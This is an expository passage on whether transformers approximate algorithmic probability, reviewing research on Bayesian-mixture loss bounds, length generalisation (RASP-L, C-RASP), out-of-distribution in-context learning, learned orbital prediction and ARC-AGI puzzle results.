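The distances from the exact posterior, and the scores based on them, are specific to one universal machine and one way of weighting its programs. Another machine might give quite different posteriors, because the longest programs in the benchmark take 37 bits to encode and translating between two machines could easily take as many. Ozelim and Zenil tested this only indirectly. When they replaced the induction posterior for programs of up to six instructions with the one for up to 13, the number of configurations below the midpoint stayed at 77 of the 80 that had completed both tasks. Their machine also ranks the complexity of short strings much as a separate family of machines does, with a correlation of about 0.91. Nobody has yet scored the models against a posterior from that other family.

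Some conclusions hold for any choice of machine. For example, if a Bayesian mixture gives weight w to the program that produced a string, the mixture's total loss on the string is at most log₂(1/w) bits, because that program's own loss is zero.

In the continuation task, the loss was more than 10 bits for 86.7% of the 23,998 pairs of a configuration and a string, and more than 20 bits for 39.3%. A random typist would have a loss of more than 10 bits on only half of the strings, and never more than 14.3 bits. On average, the language models' loss was 1.86 bits per symbol higher than the random typist's, or about 12 bits per string. Taken together, the models therefore did not behave like mixtures that give the random typist a weight of more than about 1/4,000.

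This finding holds for every prior, but it is weaker than it sounds. A language model's mixture would have to cover all the processes behind human text, and it might well give a weight below 1/4,000 to a random typist or a short program on an unnamed machine. The strings have at most nine symbols, counting the end as one, which is too few to rule out such small weights.

How the total loss grows should be more informative than its size, because the total loss of a mixture that contains the true program must eventually stop growing. Between the fifth and the eighth step after the first, the models still lost 2.3 bits per symbol, about 1.7 of which came from misjudging whether the string had ended. The loss from predicting the string's binary digits was only 0.6 bits per symbol and falling, as it would for a Bayesian mixture that was finding the right program. The evidence against every Bayesian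 account is therefore weakest for the digit predictions, which chat formatting distorts least.

The copied errors and the lost answers do not depend on the score either, since they concern only what the models answered. The same is true of a result from the mirrored tasks, in which Ozelim and Zenil gave the models each task twice, the second time with every 0 and 1 swapped. The median model's two answers mirrored each other only 52% of the time. A Bayesian predictor could have a prior that treats 0 and 1 differently, as the researchers' own machine did before they corrected it. But such a prior should matter less as examples accumulate, and the models had usually seen enough examples to determine the answer.

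## Prediction outside the training distribution

A Bayesian mixture predicts only with the hypotheses it contains, and evidence cannot raise the weight of a hypothesis whose prior weight is zero. Mixtures of different hypotheses may still make nearly the same predictions on familiar data, as the memorising and generalising predictors do when there are many training tasks. Their predictions can differ more on unfamiliar data, which should therefore help to distinguish the three accounts.

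Data can be unfamiliar in several ways. Suppose a transformer has trained on strings of up to 50 symbols in which each run of zeros is either one or two longer than the run before. A string of 200 symbols whose runs grow in the same way is unfamiliar because of its length. A string whose runs grow by three is a new task from a known class, and a string whose runs double belongs to a new class.

| Account | Longer sequences | New task, known class | New class |
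|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic probability | Extends, since a short program need not mention length | Learns it, at a cost set by the length of the rule | Learns it in the same way, at a higher cost if the rule is longer |
| Pattern matching | Extends if earlier matches still identify the next symbol | Succeeds if the features it compares suit the task | Succeeds only where those features happen to fit |
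| Memorised tasks | Extends if the stored procedure works at any length | Uses the closest stored task | Uses the closest stored task, or several in turn |

The table describes ideal predictors, but a transformer has too few layers to run every short program. A single failure therefore does not refute the claim that it approximates algorithmic probability. Research on longer sequences has come closest to listing in advance which programs the approximation should cover.

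### Longer sequences and the Chomsky hierarchy

The Chomsky hierarchy sorts tasks by the memory a machine needs for them. Regular tasks need only a fixed number of internal states, context-free tasks also need a stack, and context-sensitive tasks need a tape the machine can read and write. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) used the hierarchy to predict which networks would work on inputs longer than those they were trained on. They trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks with inputs of up to 40 symbols and tested them on inputs of 41 to 500. The table gives the percentage of correct output symbols for the best network of each kind, including the Tape-RNN, a recurrent network with a tape attached.

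| Task | Level | Chance | RNN | Tape-RNN | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Regular | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 |
| Compare first and last symbol | Regular | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96.4 |
| Reverse a string | Context-free | 50 | 62.0 | 100 | 60.9 | 62.3 |
| Duplicate a string | Context-sensitive | 50 | 50.3 | 100 | 57.6 | 52.8 |
| Add binary numbers | Context-sensitive | 50 | 50.3 | 100 | 55.5 | 54.3 |
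| Sort symbols | Context-sensitive | 20 | 27.9 | 70.7 | 99.3 | 91.9 |

The hierarchy predicts the results of the plain and tape-equipped recurrent networks fairly well, but not those of the transformers. Transformers failed on parity, at the lowest level, and did well at sorting, at the highest. Sorting a few kinds of symbol only requires counting each kind.

Delétang and colleagues suspected that position codes caused transformers to fail on longer strings. In a transformer trained to reverse strings, the first layer's activations looked normal for 50 symbols but very different for 150. Position codes may also have caused the collapse beyond 256 symbols in the transformers trained on random programs. But they cannot be the whole explanation, because transformers without position codes also failed on parity, which doesn't depend on the order of the bits.

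### Tasks with a short parallel program

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, proposed a hierarchy better suited to transformers, based on RASP-L, a restricted version of the RASP language. A RASP-L program has no loops, works with small whole numbers, and can only compare positions or step to a neighbouring one. They conjecture that a transformer will probably extend to longer inputs if one short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. The training data must also be varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fails on longer inputs. Zhou and colleagues say this preference for the shortest program that fits the data is like Solomonoff induction.

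Copying illustrates the conjecture. Given the prompt d a c b >, the network must write the four letters again. Once it has written d a, an induction head finds the a in the prompt and copies the letter after it, c. The same procedure works for five letters or 500, as long as no letter occurs twice in the prompt.

Now suppose that the prompt contains only two kinds of letter, as in a b a a b >. After the network has written a b a, the next letter should be a. The latest letter, a, has occurred four times before, and b followed it three times, so an induction head favours b. Matching longer stretches helps only until the prompt is long enough for those stretches to repeat too. A random string of 50 such letters contains, on average, less than one pair of matching ten-letter stretches, but a string of 500 contains more than a hundred. A program that works at every length has to find the letter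 at the corresponding position in the prompt, and RASP-L excludes the arithmetic on positions that this requires.

The transformers behaved as the conjecture predicts. After training on strings of up to 40 distinct symbols, they copied strings of 50 perfectly, but when strings used only two symbols, they failed to copy ones longer than those in training. They could also handle longer inputs when counting from one number to another, sorting, and finding the most frequent symbol. On parity and addition, they did no better than chance once the input was five symbols longer than in training.

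Variety in the training data mattered too. A network that learned to count from sequences of many lengths could handle sequences about twice as long as those in training, but one trained on a single length could not handle longer ones. This fits the conjecture, because a program that always stops after the same number of symbols also fits data of a single length.

Better evidence comes from tasks that Zhou and colleagues changed so that a shorter program would solve them. For parity, they labelled each bit, as in a 0 b 0 c 1 d 1 e 0, and had the network write + c − d +. The signs show that the count of 1s is even at the start, odd after the 1 at c, and even again after the 1 at d. Each step depends only on the last sign and the next 1, so a short RASP-L program can produce this output. Most networks trained on more than 35 bits then gave perfect answers for 50 bits. But when the task was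 to find the most frequent symbol, one set of intermediate steps, which no short RASP-L program can produce, made networks generalise less well to longer inputs.

For addition, the researchers labelled the digits and had the network write the answer from right to left, so that each carry depended only on what the network had just written. Most networks trained on more than 40 digits could then add 50-digit numbers in which a carry passes through every digit. Networks that wrote the answer from left to right could not do this until their training data contained carry chains of many lengths.

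*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) gives a reason to doubt the conjecture. A large network with random weights mixes many computations chaotically, so a short RASP program may exist without being easy to learn. Another weakness is that RASP-L has no complete formal definition, so a program might exist even if researchers fail to find one.

### From a conjecture to theorems

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) addressed this second weakness with C-RASP, a fully defined language based on counting. A C-RASP program can count the earlier positions that meet a condition, add and compare counts, and combine the results with "and" and "not". For example, it can check whether a string contains more a's than b's by comparing two counts. In one version, it can also use nearby positions and repeating position patterns,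 such as every second symbol.

"A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers" proves that an idealised learner generalises to longer inputs on any task with a C-RASP program. Among the transformers that give correct outputs on all inputs up to length n/2, the learner chooses one with nearly the lowest penalty for layers, heads, numerical precision, large weights, and attention to distant positions. The penalty leaves only finitely many possible algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, so only correct ones remain once n is large enough.

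This is induction by elimination with a preference for simplicity, so it resembles Solomonoff's method, but its measure of simplicity comes from the transformer's architecture. The proof does not specify how large n has to be. It also assumes that the learner fits every input up to length n/2 perfectly, whereas real training uses gradient descent on a sample of inputs.

Huang and colleagues also proved that the guarantee does not cover some tasks. For any task it does cover, processing the second half of a 2N-symbol input requires at most C log N bits of information about the first half, where C depends on the transformer but not on N. If C were 10 and the logarithm had base 2, the limit for a first half of 10,000 symbols would be about 133 bits. Copying 10,000 random bits requires all 10,000, so no single transformer of this kind can copy arbitrary strings of every length.

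In experiments on 17 regular languages, transformers were trained on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested on strings of 101 to 150. Thirteen of the languages have C-RASP programs, and the other four provably have none. The transformers generalised to the longer strings on the 13 and failed on the four. One of the four requires only remembering whether the last symbol other than e was a b, which a machine with two states can do.

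In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) found a procedure that decides whether a regular language has a C-RASP program. They tested its predictions on 125 languages by training transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and testing them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect for languages with a program and fell quickly beyond the training length for the others. The researchers chose each network's size and settings by its accuracy on the longest strings and plotted the best successful run. The results therefore show how well transformers can generalize to longer strings, which is better than they would reliably do in a single run.

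Two of the languages look almost alike, but the transformers generalised very differently on them. Strings in one consist of the blocks ab and bbaa, and strings in the other consist of ab and aabb. In both, the network has to track its position within the current block.

In the language with bbaa, each such block passes through height −1 twice, once on the way down and once on the way up, and reaches −2 exactly once. At height −1, a C-RASP program can therefore compare how many times the string has stepped down to −1 and to −2. If the numbers are equal, the string is on its way back up. In the language with aabb, both kinds of block reach height 1, but only aabb reaches 2. The total number of times the string has reached 2 therefore does not show whether it has done so in the current block. This second language has no C-RASP program, because it fails a simple necessary condition that Yang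 and colleagues derive. Yet a short program for an ordinary computer can track either language.

Transformers can fail to extend to longer strings even when a C-RASP program exists for the task. One such task is to recognise strings in which the number of a's is even and at most 50, which a program can do by listing the allowed counts (0, 2, 4 and so on). *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains this failure by the size of the program. The list has 26 entries, whereas a program that checks for more than 50 a's only has to store the number 50, which takes six bits. For two large classes of C-RASP programs, the paper proves that the number of training strings sufficient for extension grows at most exponentially with program size. If the limit is k instead of 50, this bound is exponential in k for the even-count task but only polynomial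 in k for checking whether there are more than k a's, a task on which transformers extended almost perfectly.

The explanation is plausible but not proven. An upper limit on how many strings suffice does not show that the parity task needs that many, and the limit assumes a learner that can search through all the programs. Zetzsche and colleagues note that, for C-RASP in general, nobody can compute how long the training strings need to be.

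These results favour the algorithmic account in one respect, because networks generalise beyond the training distribution when a short program fits the task. But C-RASP is not a universal language, and it has no program for the ordinary parity task, which a universal machine can solve with a short one. Transformers mostly generalise on counting, comparing counts and finding matches, all of which a broad version of the pattern-matching account allows.

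A model's architecture can affect how well it generalises to longer inputs. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) describes transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for harder inputs. They generalised to longer inputs better than the baseline methods did on parity, addition and copying. A loop lets a network compute parity step by step without a separate layer for every bit, so the program is shorter than it would be for an ordinary transformer.

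### Tasks beyond the range of the training tasks

The task-diversity threshold concerns new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, studied tasks from outside that distribution, again using linear regression. Each task was a vector w of length 1 in ten dimensions. The training vectors all lay within an angle φ of a fixed direction, forming a cap on the unit sphere. The test vectors could point in any direction.

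With narrow caps, the networks did well only on tasks inside the cap. When φ reached about 120°, or about 135° with noisy examples, they did almost equally well on the whole sphere.

A Bayesian predictor whose prior covers only the cap could not do this, however many examples it saw. For φ = 120° and a task in exactly the opposite direction, at 180°, the best it can do is choose a vector at the edge of the cap, 60° away from the right one. Its average squared error is then

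|w − ŵ|² = 2 − 2 cos 60° = 1,

which is no better than always predicting zero. The transformers therefore matched neither the memorising predictor nor the generalising predictor for their training distribution. Those with wide caps behaved much like ordinary least squares, a standard formula that makes no assumption about where w lies.

The untrained region is smaller than the angles suggest. In ten dimensions, most directions are nearly perpendicular to any given one, so a cap of 120° contains about 94% of the sphere's surface and a cap of 135° more than 99%. But networks trained on a cap of 45°, which contains less than 1% of the surface, already did better outside it than the Bayesian predictor.

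The number of training tasks mattered as well as their spread. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 more networks on between 4 and 2,048 tasks. Networks trained on too few tasks memorised them. Those trained on many tasks could handle new ones, but only within the training cap if it was narrow, and across the whole sphere if it was wide.

The trade-off between loss and complexity that Wurgaft and colleagues proposed might explain this. A predictor limited to the cap has to store the cap's direction and width. This information lowers the loss when there are few examples, but it helps less as the cap widens. Least squares is simpler and almost as accurate when the cap is wide. Goddard and colleagues leave open which prior would produce their networks' predictions.

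The tails of the training-task distribution also affect how easily a model can learn unusual tasks from examples. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2026) compares distributions in which extreme tasks are very rare with heavy-tailed ones, in which they are less rare. If a task is described by a single number ten units from the centre, its density under a standard normal distribution is e^(−50) times the density at the centre, so a Bayesian predictor needs about 72 bits of evidence to make up the difference. Under Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed, it needs only about ten. If each example provided two bits, the predictor would need about 36 examples in the first case and five in the second.

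But heavy tails also let a few extreme tasks strongly affect the training loss, which makes it a less reliable guide to performance on new tasks when there are few training tasks. Azizian and Hasan derive error bounds that show both effects, and report that experiments with random processes agree with them. The theory suggests that part of a transformer's success on distant tasks comes from the choice of training data.

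### New classes of task

Steve Yadlowsky, Lyric Doshi and Nilesh Tripuraneni reported an early negative result in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (2023). They trained transformers on several classes of function, such as linear functions and sine waves. Given examples from one of these classes, the transformers identified the class and predicted almost as well as a model specialised for that class. The transformers did much worse on functions outside the training classes, including sums of functions from two classes they had learned separately.

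In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (2024), Qixun Wang and colleagues found that transformers given examples of a new kind of function behaved as if they were fitting the best function from the classes they were trained on. If the transformers approximated algorithmic probability, a sum of two familiar functions should be easy to learn, because its program is only slightly longer than the two separate programs combined. The results better fit the view that transformers memorise tasks, at least for networks trained on a few narrow classes. Language models train on far more varied data and may generalise better than these results suggest.

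A model may also perform a new task by carrying out familiar ones in sequence. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, start from the fact that a Bayesian predictor can never select a task that its prior gives zero weight. They then consider a task that divides into familiar steps, such as extracting a field from a record, converting it and combining the results. If someone supplies the plan, the model only has to recognise and perform each step. But errors accumulate. If each of 20 steps has an independent 98% chance of success and any error is fatal, the whole task succeeds 67% of the time.

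This helps explain how a model that has only stored tasks could do something new. But the theory does not cover finding the plan, which may be the hardest part of the induction. If the model finds the plan itself, it must either have stored similar plans or search among possible ones.

Tong and colleagues also consider familiar tasks with unfamiliar instructions. For example, some speakers of Indian English use "revert" to mean "reply", while in a model's coding data it mostly means "undo". Suppose this word provides 10 bits of evidence for the wrong task and each worked example provides 2 bits for the right one. If the word appears only once, more than five examples outweigh it. If every example comes with its own misleading instruction worth 3 bits, each additional example adds a net 1 bit of evidence for the wrong task.

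In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, Adrian de Wynter (2025) tested language models on formal tasks such as parity, using many different prompts. As the number of examples grew, the choice of model and the wording of the prompt mattered less. But the models remained sensitive to differences between the examples and the test inputs, especially with prompts for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy also varied widely between tasks of similar formal complexity. De Wynter concludes that the models learn from examples but transfer what they learn to new tasks only to a limited extent. The variation between tasks is weaker evidence of limited transfer than it may seem, because a task's level in the Chomsky hierarchy is also a poor guide to whether small transformers generalise on it.

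### Orbits without Newton's law

A model can predict new data well without having found the law behind the data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, which it did accurately. They then trained it further on a small amount of data to output the force on a planet. Under Newton's law, the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. The transformer's forces did not follow this law, and the formula the researchers found to describe them changed with the sample of solar systems.

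This failure is striking because accurate positions almost determine the acceleration. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are a planet's positions at three successive times separated by a short interval h, its acceleration is approximately

(x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁) / h².

A network can predict a planet's position without using forces. Each planet moves in nearly an ellipse around its star, so the network can fit an ellipse to the earlier positions and continue along it. This is closer to Kepler's description of the orbits than to Newton's explanation of them.

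The result is evidence against the idea that a network that compresses its data well must learn the shortest program that generates them, in a form it can use for other purposes. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the network's predictions approximate Solomonoff's, because Solomonoff's theorem is only about predicting the next symbol. A mixture over programs may predict orbits well using many programs that don't include force. A more direct test of the algorithmic account would use new solar systems in which ellipses and Newton's law predict different positions, for example because two planets pass close to each other.

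### Puzzles, reasoning and search

The strongest evidence that models can succeed on new tasks comes from the successors to the grid puzzles on which language models did poorly in 2023. On ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format, the best score rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to a verified 92.5% in July 2026. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small interactive environments whose rules a system must discover by acting in them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it in September 2026 with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test.

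These scores are hard to explain if current systems only recall sequences. They do not show which of the other accounts is right, because they measure a whole system and not only its next-token predictions. For example, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the same model scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own methods for managing the context.

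Systems that do well on such puzzles reason at length before they answer. Reasoning in writing removes some of the limits on what a transformer can do in a single pass through its layers, as it did for parity in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues. It also makes search possible. Suppose that a model proposes the right rule for a puzzle only 1% of the time, but can reliably reject wrong rules by checking them against the examples. If its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 is right is

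1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

A predictor can therefore score highly while giving the right rule little weight. The tests against exact posteriors had the opposite limitation, since they measured only immediate predictions.

Search can also bring a system closer to Solomonoff induction than its underlying model is. If a model writes many programs at random and keeps those that reproduce the examples, the frequencies of the remaining programs follow Bayes' rule, with the model's probabilities as the prior. If the model writes short programs more often, the system will favour simple explanations. This could happen even if the model built every program by recombining memorised pieces of code.

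Training on similar puzzles makes the scores still harder to interpret. Developers can train on the public puzzles and generate many more like them, so a hidden test puzzle may be a new task of a familiar kind, built from operations such as reflecting a shape, filling an enclosed area or continuing a line. A system that stores these operations and searches combinations of them could solve many puzzles whose complete rules it has never seen, even if it could not learn a rule that needs an unfamiliar operation.
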